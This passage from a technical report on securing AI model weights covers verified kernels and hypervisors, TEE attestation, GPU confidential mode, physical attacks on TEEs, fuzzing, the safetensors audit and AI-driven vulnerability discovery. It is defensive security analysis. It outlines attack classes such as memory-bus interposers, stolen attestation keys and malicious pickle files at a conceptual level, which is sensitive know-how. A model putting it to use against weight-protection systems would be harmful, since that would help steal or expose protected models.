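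| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved (completed 2026) | Not reported |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | Not reported | Not reported |

The multicore version of seL4 still lacks a finished proof. Nearly every data-centre processor has many cores, so a model developer could not simply install the proved kernel on its servers and keep the guarantee.

The proofs have an impressive record where they apply. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that no one has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof was finished. People have found defects in unverified versions, including the multicore one, and in the unverified parts of verified versions, such as the boot code. The Foundation is describing a product it promotes, but comparing proved and unproved code within one project gives better evidence than comparing different kernels would.

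### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions under which the theorems hold. The right-hand column applies them to a server that holds model weights.

| Assumption | What could go wrong on a server with weights |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly, which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel, are correct | A mistake there could expose one program's data to another |
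| The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and no one has tampered with it | A chip flaw or a physical attack could bypass the kernel |
| The assembly code manages caches and stored address translations correctly | A program could keep using memory after losing the right to it |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a valid starting state | The kernel could start in a state that the proofs never considered |
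| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | An accelerator or network card could read the data key or overwrite the kernel |
| For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can flow | Secrets could leak through timing, which the model omits |

Direct memory access (DMA) is a particular problem for AI. Network cards and accelerators use it to read and write main memory without going through the processor, because copying terabytes through the processor would be slow. Hardware called an IOMMU can restrict each device to certain addresses, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified version of the kernel covers the IOMMU. The original confidentiality proof was stricter. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the work took place, list DMA and device interrupts among the features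 that had to be turned off. A small key service might manage under those restrictions if its network driver copied data through the processor, but a server that feeds accelerators could not.

Researchers are still working to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks between programs, but the proof depends partly on chip makers. Sison (2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors in earlier tests had no way to clear some of the internal state that one program leaves behind for the next, which made certain timing channels impossible to close.

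### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

In June 2026, Amazon made the Nitro Isolation Engine, a formally verified isolation component, generally available to cloud customers (InfoQ, 2026). Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor creates virtual machines, allocates their resources and schedules them. On servers with the new Graviton5 processor, the hypervisor no longer has direct access to customers' memory. For any operation that touches a virtual machine's data, it must send a request to the Isolation Engine, a smaller program running beneath it, which checks the request before carrying it out.

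The engine is a separation kernel, a term John Rushby coined in 1981 for a minimal component that only keeps compartments apart. It separates virtual machines mainly through address tables, which map the memory each machine sees to real memory in the server. If the tables never give two machines the same private page, neither can read the other's data through an ordinary memory access. Moving decisions about scheduling and allocation elsewhere made the engine small enough to verify.

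Amazon wrote the isolation engine in μRust, a restricted form of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. Each function has a contract that specifies what must hold before it runs and what will hold afterwards. For example, one contract covers a virtual processor's request to turn itself on. The processor must already be running to make the request, so the engine returns an "already on" error and leaves everything else in the system unchanged. The contracts also require every function to finish. To connect the contracts to security, Amazon proved that they refine a simpler model in which each operation is a single step, and then proved noninterference for that model.

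The Isabelle models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 in December 2025. Amazon also used separate tools to verify the locks and other mechanisms that coordinate work between processor cores. By contrast, seL4's multicore proof is still under way.

Amazon's descriptions of what the proofs cover differ, and the narrower ones are safer to rely on. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced that the engine was proved to behave as specified "for all operations". Chong, Dockins and colleagues repeat this phrase in a 2026 conference abstract but then give a narrower list of what the proofs currently cover. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi likewise limits the result to the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine.

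| Proved by mid-2026 | Planned |
|---|---|
| Core operations for managing virtual machines | Management of PCI devices |
| Power management for virtual machines, and various utility operations | Handling of virtual interrupts |
| Some of the handling of memory faults and similar errors | Other major parts of the engine that affect security |
| For the covered operations: correct results, no memory errors or crashes, confidentiality and integrity | Access for third parties to inspect the source code and proofs |

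The missing device proofs matter for model weights because AI accelerators connect to the server over PCIe. A developer would most want proofs of how the engine handles such devices. For now the engine runs only on Graviton5, a general-purpose processor, so it suits a key service better than a large model. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists running AI models without exposing their weights to operators as a requirement for confidential computing, but the published proofs do not yet cover this.

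The theorems also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon addresses timing leaks through how it allocates hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design in which customers never share a processor core's fastest caches. This is a sensible precaution, but no proof supports it. Until Amazon opens the engine's source code and proofs to reviewers, outsiders have to accept its account of the theorems, although the general-purpose library it built for the proofs is already open source.

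### Other verified hypervisors and firmware

Amazon calls its hypervisor the first formally verified one in a commercial cloud. The words "in a commercial cloud" matter because a university research project had already produced SeKVM, a version of Linux's KVM hypervisor with a proof that it protects virtual machines (Columbia Engineering, 2021). SeKVM showed that researchers could verify the security of an existing hypervisor for multicore machines by moving the critical work into a small core, without verifying all of Linux.

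Researchers have applied similar methods to Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an optional feature of recent Arm processors. CCA lets a virtual machine run in a "realm" whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. The hypervisor still decides when the realm runs and how much memory it gets, but a layer of firmware checks the hypervisor's requests. The researchers proved that the firmware's specification behaves like an ideal machine in which realms are perfectly separate. Their proof assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and any device with direct memory access. It therefore covers malicious devices, which seL4's proofs exclude by assumption, provided the hardware enforces its own checks correctly. It does not cover an attacker with physical access to the server, who could attach a probe to the memory.

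Android's protected hypervisor, pKVM, keeps virtual machines safe from the phone's Linux kernel. Researchers have written a precise specification of much of its behaviour and checked the running hypervisor against it during tests. Like AWS's comparison of the two Cedar engines, this testing can find bugs but cannot rule them out.

### What a proved component does for the weights

Suppose a developer runs the key service and the serving program in separate virtual machines on a verified hypervisor. An attacker sends the serving program a malformed request and takes it over. If the assumptions behind the hypervisor's proof hold, the attacker still cannot read the key service's memory, so he does not get the data keys for the developer's other models. A bug in the serving program's operating system doesn't change this, because that operating system runs inside the same virtual machine as the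 program.

An attacker who controls a program that is supposed to have the plaintext weights can send them over any network connection that the program's compartment allows. The hypervisor's proof remains correct, since no data has crossed a forbidden boundary. Similarly, a verified decryption routine returns the right plaintext to any program that supplies the right key.

The compartments also need the right configuration. seL4's integrity theorem, for example, does not separate two components if one has write access to the other. seL4 includes a tool that sets up the system from a written description and, for some versions, a proof that the result matches the description. A person still has to decide which connections the description should contain. A keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) warns that each part of a system may behave exactly as proved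 while the whole remains unpredictable.

The same proofs give more protection if the developer puts the loader and the serving program in separate compartments. If they share one, anyone who breaks into the serving program may find the data key as well as the weights. A separate loader can decrypt the file and pass on only the plaintext, so the key stays in the loader's compartment. The attacker then has to move the whole file out instead of a 32-byte key.

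## Attestation: checking which code receives the key

A verified loader keeps the data key safe only if the key service gives the key to that loader and no other code. An attacker who controls the host could start an altered copy, which would request the key in the same way and then leak it. The access rules described earlier guard against this by requiring an attested machine, but they rely on other software to check the signed report from the machine's hardware. The loader must also run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or the host could read the key once it arrived.

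The main server TEEs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor does not have.

### From boot to decryption

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a model inside TEEs. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. With a fresh challenge added, their method of releasing the data key works as follows:

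1. As the protected machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into one measurement. This is called measured boot.
2. The key service sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
3. The loader creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It asks the hardware for a report containing the measurement, the challenge and the public key. The hardware signs the report with its attestation key.
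4. The key service checks the signature, the certificates that link the attestation key to the manufacturer, and the challenge. It also checks that the measurement is on its approved list and that debugging is off.
5. The service encrypts the data key with the public key from the report and sends it back.
6. The loader decrypts the data key with its private key, then decrypts the weights, all inside the TEE.

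If *cᵢ* is the *i*-th piece of software and *H* is a hash function, a typical rule for building the measurement is:

> *M*₀ = 0, and *Mᵢ* = *H*(*Mᵢ*₋₁ followed by *H*(*cᵢ*)).

Changing any component, or the order in which components load, changes the final value. An attacker cannot feasibly find different software that produces the same value.

The signed report has to contain the public key. Otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine report, attach his own public key and receive the data key. The challenge prevents him from reusing an old report after the private key matching its public key has leaked.

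The data key is often stored encrypted beside the weights. The loader sends the encrypted key to the key service, which decrypts it with a master key that never leaves the service.

### A flawed program attests correctly

A measurement identifies code but does not show whether the code is safe. Suppose the loader contains the faulty offset check from the start of this report, which lets a client read memory outside the permitted region. The loader has the same measurement every time it starts, and that measurement is on the approved list. Every check in the six steps works as intended, so the key service releases the data key, and an attacker uses the flaw to read it.

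Old releases create a similar danger. If the developer fixes a flaw in the loader but leaves the old measurement on the approved list, an attacker who controls the host can start the old version, which will receive the key, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. For each release, the service must add the new measurement and remove the old one.

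A program can also behave dangerously because of data that the measurement does not cover, such as a settings file it reads after starting. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system that Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages inside AMD and Nvidia TEEs. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives "Never trust data outside your measurement" as the first lesson. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy guarantees. According to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), one of the eight was that the attestation did not guarantee freshness, which the challenge in step 2 is meant to provide. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta addressed the issues before launch.

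### From a measurement back to source code

People review source code, but the hardware measures compiled files. An attacker who breaks into the build system can add malicious code after the review, and the key service will approve the compiled file if someone copies its measurement onto the list of approved measurements.

A reproducible build solves this by making the same source always produce the same file. Several people build the program separately and compare the results. If the files are identical, an attacker would have had to compromise every build environment, or a tool they all share, to insert anything. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program and packaging it for the TEE, because a single differing timestamp in the package changes the measurement. Where this is impractical, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest analysing the compiled program and comparing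 it with the source, although this method is slower and less certain.

A signature on the release shows that the holder of the signing key approved it, but not whether that person also signed a second, malicious version for one particular server. A public, append-only log can reveal this if machines trust only software listed in it, because the malicious version then has to appear in the log, where somebody may notice it. One short hash covers all the log's entries, so the operator cannot alter or remove an old entry without changing a hash that outsiders have already saved.

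Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and record it in such a log. The user's device encrypts the request's key so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can decrypt it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any interface that, like a "break glass" account, would let staff bypass the protections during an outage.

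Researchers can download the published software, check the log and run a release on a Mac. But the version they run has a kernel and boot process adapted for virtual machines, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple has released source code for only some components. Outsiders can therefore match a measurement to a compiled release, but can only partly trace it to source code.

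Private Cloud Compute protects users' data rather than model weights, but a model developer could apply the same rule to its key service and release the data key only to logged builds. A log of measurements does not reveal the source code, so the developer could publish the log and show the code only to auditors.

### Where the key service should run

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets. All parties can inspect its source, and the same program can run many models, so it may rarely need to change. It can communicate with the outside only through one channel on the host. The paper considers three places for the key service:

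| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | May have built-in support for checking reports | Whoever takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights, and so can the provider |
| A machine the developer owns | The provider cannot edit the policy | The developer has to build the service, secure its connection and check reports correctly |
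| Inside the TEE | The master key never leaves the TEE | Difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the third option is effectively necessary to meet RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5. For especially dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

The paper describes a reference design for running finished models and does not cover training or the connections between accelerators. It warns that an insecure backup of the weights would defeat the design's protections. Inside the TEE, the loader still depends on an operating system and on large libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

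In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked confidential computing, the general name for these methods, as the fourth most important priority. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which discloses that it could profit from some of the recommendations.

### Adding the accelerator

The processor's TEE does not cover the accelerator, and the host can observe traffic on the PCIe connection between them. Nvidia's H100 was the first commercial graphics processor with a confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out how that mode operates from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

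Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each accelerator chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware and derives an attestation key from the identity key and measurements of that firmware. Software inside the protected virtual machine then requests a signed report of 64 measurements from the chip. The software checks the certificates, checks with Nvidia that none have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If these checks pass, the user can allow the chip to accept work.

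The driver and the accelerator also agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. To send the weights, software in the virtual machine encrypts them with a session key and places them in memory that the host can read. The accelerator copies them from there and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

The virtual machine's measurement covers the software that checks the accelerator. A key service that approves this measurement can therefore rely on the check, as long as the loader requests the data key only after the accelerator has passed.

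*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 11.5% to 20.2% in tests of two open models on a single H100.

### What outsiders could inspect

A matching measurement shows that the accelerator is running firmware that Nvidia approved. Outsiders cannot rebuild that firmware because its source is secret. Gu and colleagues could examine the open-source drivers and the traffic between the processor and the accelerator:

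| Part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control registers | Simulated an attacker reading all 4.2 million positions | 99.78% returned zero; 1,042 still returned other values, mostly with no public explanation |
| Commands to the accelerator's control processor | Intercepted commands and copied the shared memory | Contents encrypted; headers and queue positions readable and open to tampering |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Intercepted 4,394 transfers | Contents encrypted; timing may reveal the size of larger transfers |
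| Wiping of used memory | Traced how the driver signs commands | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| Nvidia's CUDA software, which transfers weights and starts calculations | Observed its calls to other software | Security unknown because the source is closed |

The last row matters most for model weights. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA request the right kinds of encryption keys, but they could only infer how it uses them, so the description above of encrypted weight transfer is partly their reconstruction. None of the leaks they found exposed weights. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers and signals that remain unencrypted.

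They also tested only one accelerator at a time. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia has since added a mode for several H100s, but it leaves the links between them unencrypted for speed, so anyone who can tap those links can read whatever crosses them. Gu and colleagues expected Nvidia to encrypt these links in Blackwell, its next generation of chips.

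### Proving the key-release protocol

Two correct programs can still exchange messages insecurely. Tamarin and ProVerif are protocol provers, tools that search for flaws in such exchanges. They usually assume an attacker who can read, block, alter and replay every message but cannot break the encryption or forge a signature without the key.

A Tamarin user describes each participant as a set of rules. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), for example, a rule lets a TEE sign its program's measurement and a fresh random number with a hardware key. Tamarin's search may never finish. When it does finish, it returns either a proof that covers every possible run of the protocol or an example of an attack, as *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (2021) explains.

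For the six steps above, the main property would be:

> The service releases the data key for challenge *c* and public key *P* only if an approved program in a TEE has created *P* and requested a report containing *c* and *P*. Each such request leads to at most one release.

*SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing* gives a similar property in ProVerif's language:

```
event(accepted(data)) ==> inj-event(sent(data))
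```

For each time the verifier accepts a report, the genuine hardware must have sent it on a separate earlier occasion. A replayed report breaks this rule because the verifier accepts it twice but the hardware sent it only once. If the designer forgot to include *P* in the signed report, the prover could return the attack described earlier, in which the attacker attaches his own public key to someone else's report.

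In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA*, Sardar extended a model of Intel TDX to cover the initialisation phase before attestation. The prover then found violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy for the trusted computing base that Intel claimed. Earlier work could not have found these violations because it modelled only the attestation protocol.

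### A flaw in attested connections

Many systems combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. A TLS server normally proves its identity with a certificate, but some attested versions send the hardware report instead. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker could divert such a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE, because the report proves what the server is running but not whose server it is. One compromised TEE anywhere could therefore endanger every connection that uses these versions of TLS.

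A second flaw affected Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 tied the attestation report to a temporary key but not to the specific connection. An attacker who extracted the private half of that key could pass off their own machine to a client as the attested one. Extracting it requires physical access to the server, a side-channel attack or a similar method. No patch was available when the database published the flaw in March 2026.

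Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, used ProVerif to examine seven ways of tying a report to a connection while the two sides are still setting it up. They found all seven insecure, a problem the earlier analysis of diverted connections had missed, and they recommend attesting after the connection is complete. The paper is a working draft by people who discovered the flaws, and it lists Meta's AI system among those still vulnerable. One supplier, Privasys, switched to the recommended method in September 2026.

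Suppliers of confidential computing draw a narrower conclusion. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the fault lies in how these protocols tie a report to a connection, and that the hardware's signatures are still sound. His company, Anjuna, sells a design that it says avoids the problem. The distinction is fair, but a key service needs both the signatures and the tie to the connection to work.

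In the six-step method, an attacker gains nothing by relaying the messages, because only the holder of the loader's private key can open the reply. If that private key leaks, the attacker can read the data key. The method also does not stop someone from running the genuine loader on his own machine. If he can reach the key service and has a copy of the encrypted weights, the service will send the data key to that machine.

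### Physical attacks on protected memory

That possibility became more serious in 2025, when researchers published several attacks on TEEs that require physical access to the server. In TEE.fail, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary parts. In Battering RAM, a similar device makes several memory addresses refer to the same physical location.

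Both attacks exploit the fact that server processors always produce the same ciphertext when the same data is written to the same memory address, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that fixing this would require changing the processor's encryption hardware.

TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Someone with an attestation key can sign a false report that an approved loader is running in a TEE when the machine has no protection. TEE.fail also used the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential mode, which relies on the processor's TEE.

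AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. But according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE with protection against physical attacks. A developer who uses these processors therefore has to supply that protection with guards, locked racks and control over who handles the hardware.

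An attacker can sometimes obtain the same secrets using only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's older Milan server processors. It extracted the root secret that the chip combines with its firmware version to derive each attestation key. An attacker who has this secret can also calculate the keys for newer firmware versions, so installing an update does not restore trust in that chip.

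Guarding the data centre protects the machines inside it, but an attacker can buy the same model of processor and extract an attestation key from it elsewhere. If the key service accepts a valid report from any genuine chip, the attacker can use that key to request the developer's data key. The service should also keep a list of the individual chips in the developer's own data centres and reject reports from all others. The attacker then has to extract a key from one of the listed chips.

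## Testing code that has not been proved

Attestation can show that a server is running the approved loader, drivers and serving program, but most of that code has not been proved correct. Its developers have to rely on tests and expert review, and finding no flaws means something different for each method.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it finds best | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
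| Coverage-guided fuzzing | A running program and a way to detect failures | Crashes and memory errors on malformed input | None of the inputs tried caused a detectable failure |
| Static analysis | Source or compiled code | Known kinds of mistake, even in code that rarely runs | Nothing matched the tool's rules |
| Independent audit | Source code, documentation and experts' time | Missing checks, unclear rules and design mistakes | These experts found nothing serious in this version in the time they had |
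| Red-teaming | The working system and permission to attack it | Chains of weaknesses across software, staff and buildings | This team did not reach its goal with the time and access it had |

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tester first compiles the program with extra instructions that record which branches run. The fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, such as small weight files, and changes them at random. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further.

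Suppose a loader accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes. A random file has one chance in 4.3 billion of starting correctly. But if the loader checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes it run new code, so the fuzzer can find the four bytes separately, in about 1,000 guesses total.

A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise failure. A crash is obvious, but a program that reads outside its permitted memory may keep running normally. Testers therefore often add AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it touches memory outside the blocks it has reserved. No such tool can detect that an access check has let in the wrong person. To catch that error, the tester needs an independent source of correct answers, such as the Lean model that AWS compares with Cedar's production code.

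Even heavy fuzzing can miss a flaw for years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed extensively. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the frame belongs to. The number 65,535 marks a block that belongs to no slice. Real video uses only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536. Numbering starts at zero, so the last slice has the same number as the marker. The program then treats a nonexistent block as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

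The flaw had been exploitable in principle since 2010, although Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a working attack on it. Coverage probably did little to help fuzzers find it. Many fuzzers group large repeat counts together, so they would not favor a frame with 60,000 slices over one with 200.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent random inputs and none fails. If each input has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

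> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After ten million trials with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in ten million inputs of the same kind would fail.

This bound limits how often the tester's generator produces a bad input, so it is useful for predicting accidents if real inputs resemble the test inputs. It doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to construct a bad input deliberately. In the faulty offset check from the start of this report, about one random pair in 18 trillion triggers the fault, so a tester would need about 55 trillion trials for a 95% chance of seeing it, or 640 days at a million trials a second. An attacker who reads the code can construct such a pair and trigger the fault in one trial.

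A coverage-guided fuzzer also breaks the assumption of independence, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones.

### Estimating the risk that remains

*STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecology. A biologist who keeps catching new species can infer that many more remain, while one who has caught only familiar species for weeks can infer that new ones are rare. *STADS* treats each path through a program as a species and estimates *U*, the probability that the next input will take a new path. The Good–Turing formula, a standard estimate from ecology, gives:

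> *U* ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Here *f*₁ is the number of paths that exactly one of the *n* inputs has taken. If every input that exposes a new flaw also takes a new path, *U* is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a new flaw. In an example from the paper, *U* was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ after 100 hours of fuzzing. At that rate the fuzzer would need about 50 million more inputs to find a new path, which would take about 14 hours at 1,000 inputs a second.

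The estimate helps a tester decide when to stop, but it depends on the fuzzer as well as the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app that fails only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the flaw. A fuzzer that only alters weight files would miss a flaw that appears when the key service disconnects halfway through loading. The estimate still applies to an attacker with a similarly powerful fuzzer.

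Another idea is to estimate how many flaws remain by comparing the results of two fuzzers. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If two fuzzers found 20 and 15 flaws, including 10 in common, the same calculation would give 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 flaws in total. The fuzzers have found 25 between them, so five would remain.

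*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this calculation. Testers often cannot tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and the formula assumes that the two fuzzers find flaws independently. Both are likely to find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low. The paper concludes that fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about which flaws remain, even after 300 hours without a discovery. This conclusion seems too harsh if the attacker has only the same fuzzer, but about right if the attackers are a state's specialists.

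### Static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it. Simple tools search for patterns known to cause trouble. More elaborate ones follow data through the program, for example from a network request to a memory address. Both kinds can check error handlers and other code that tests seldom reach, but they often flag harmless lines, and they find only the kinds of mistake that their rules describe.

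One rule Trail of Bits wrote for a 2023 audit flags code that stores a list's length in a 32-bit number, because a list with more than about 4.3 billion entries would appear much shorter than it is. A rule like this runs quickly on millions of lines, but it would miss a loader that doesn't compare two lengths when it should, the sort of omission the auditors found by other means.

### The safetensors audit

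PyTorch, a widely used AI library, long saved models with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the machine. An attacker who supplies a malicious file can therefore take over the computer that loads it, even if the loader has no bugs. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the organization's partners could do no more with existing PyTorch files than flag suspicious ones.

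Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file has a header that lists the type, shape and position of each tensor, or block of weights, followed by the raw numbers. Nothing in the file is meant to run. An auditor therefore has the fairly small task of checking that the loader accepts only files whose headers and data agree. With pickle, an auditor would have to consider everything the file's instructions could do.

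Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to examine the library. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, describe two consultants' work over five days in March 2023. They read the Rust code and its Python interface, ran static analysers, measured test coverage and wrote new tests. They reported ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity. Six of the ten were:

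| Finding | Possible result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The loader did not check tensor positions against the file's length | Someone could append a second model in another format, so that two programs loaded different models from one file | The loader now rejects extra data |
| Calculations of tensor size could overflow | A false size could pass the check and crash the program later | The loader now checks for overflow |
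| Few tests used hostile input | Flaws in error handling could go unnoticed | More tests |
| The format did not say how to treat repeated names in the header | Different loaders could read different weights | Better documentation |
| A script for converting old models loaded pickle files unsafely | A malicious model could run code during conversion | A warning and a request for confirmation |
| The loader accepted empty tensors | Different loaders could disagree about which files are valid | Hugging Face fixed this, then reversed the fix because PyTorch produces such files |

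The overflow resembles the faulty offset check. The loader multiplied a tensor's dimensions to find its size. If a header declared a tensor of 2³² by 2³² numbers, the product, 2⁶⁴, would wrap round to zero and match an empty stretch of the file. Rust checks ordinary array accesses as the program runs, so the likely result was a crash rather than a leak of neighbouring memory.

Other methods had not found this flaw. The code passed the auditors' checks with the static analysers Clippy and Dylint. The library already had fuzzers, and its tests covered 87% of its lines, but few of the paths that handle bad input. The auditors' new tests had a similar gap. One saved and reloaded 100 random files, but its generator produced only files in which every position lay inside the file and no tensor was empty. A malicious file could violate either condition.

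Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved in April 2023, but some of these still posed a risk. For example, the conversion script could still run a malicious pickle file if the user ignored the warning. The auditors did not know whether Hugging Face used the script on its website. The security company HiddenLayer later found that an attacker could hijack models submitted to Hugging Face's conversion service, as Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports.

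Code that uses a safe file format can still have flaws. In July 2026, researchers disclosed three flaws in Hugging Face's much larger diffusers library that let a malicious model repository run code during loading (Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

Dahlgren and colleagues warn that their list is incomplete because their time was limited. The title of EleutherAI's article claims more than the text, which says that "it is impossible to prove the absence of flaws". That is true of flaws in general, but a developer could try to prove that the header and data agree, because this is a precise property of a small program. A frontier developer that writes its own weight files mainly needs this protection if an attacker can alter a stored file, or if staff load outside models on machines that can reach the weights.

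### AI vulnerability discovery in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it first released only to selected partners and open-source developers because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini and colleagues put each target program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and debug the program. They assigned copies of the model to different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed the reports to remove false or trivial ones.

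The model found the FFmpeg flaw this way, as well as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. Carlini and colleagues also tested about 7,000 entry points into programs from OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing project. Mythos Preview gained full control of execution in ten fully patched programs, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, did so in none.

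Anthropic (2026) lists confirmed flaws in OpenSSL, Linux, the Firecracker virtual machine monitor and the ML-DSA code of the encryption library libgcrypt. Some flaws on the list would not cause a crash. One function in the wolfSSL encryption library failed to check the tag on a decrypted message, so it would accept data that an attacker had altered. Another wolfSSL function stored a message's length in a 32-bit number, which let an attacker forge tags for messages larger than 4 gigabytes, a size that frontier weight files far exceed.

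The table compares Anthropic's running totals for open-source software. The first May figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the May figures for reports and patches come from Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
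| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94.2% of them. That rate does not cover the other 31,590. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this review, and these may include false positives. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed flaws include duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

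Severity ratings have been less reliable. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. As of May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

Results vary widely by project. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs and considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

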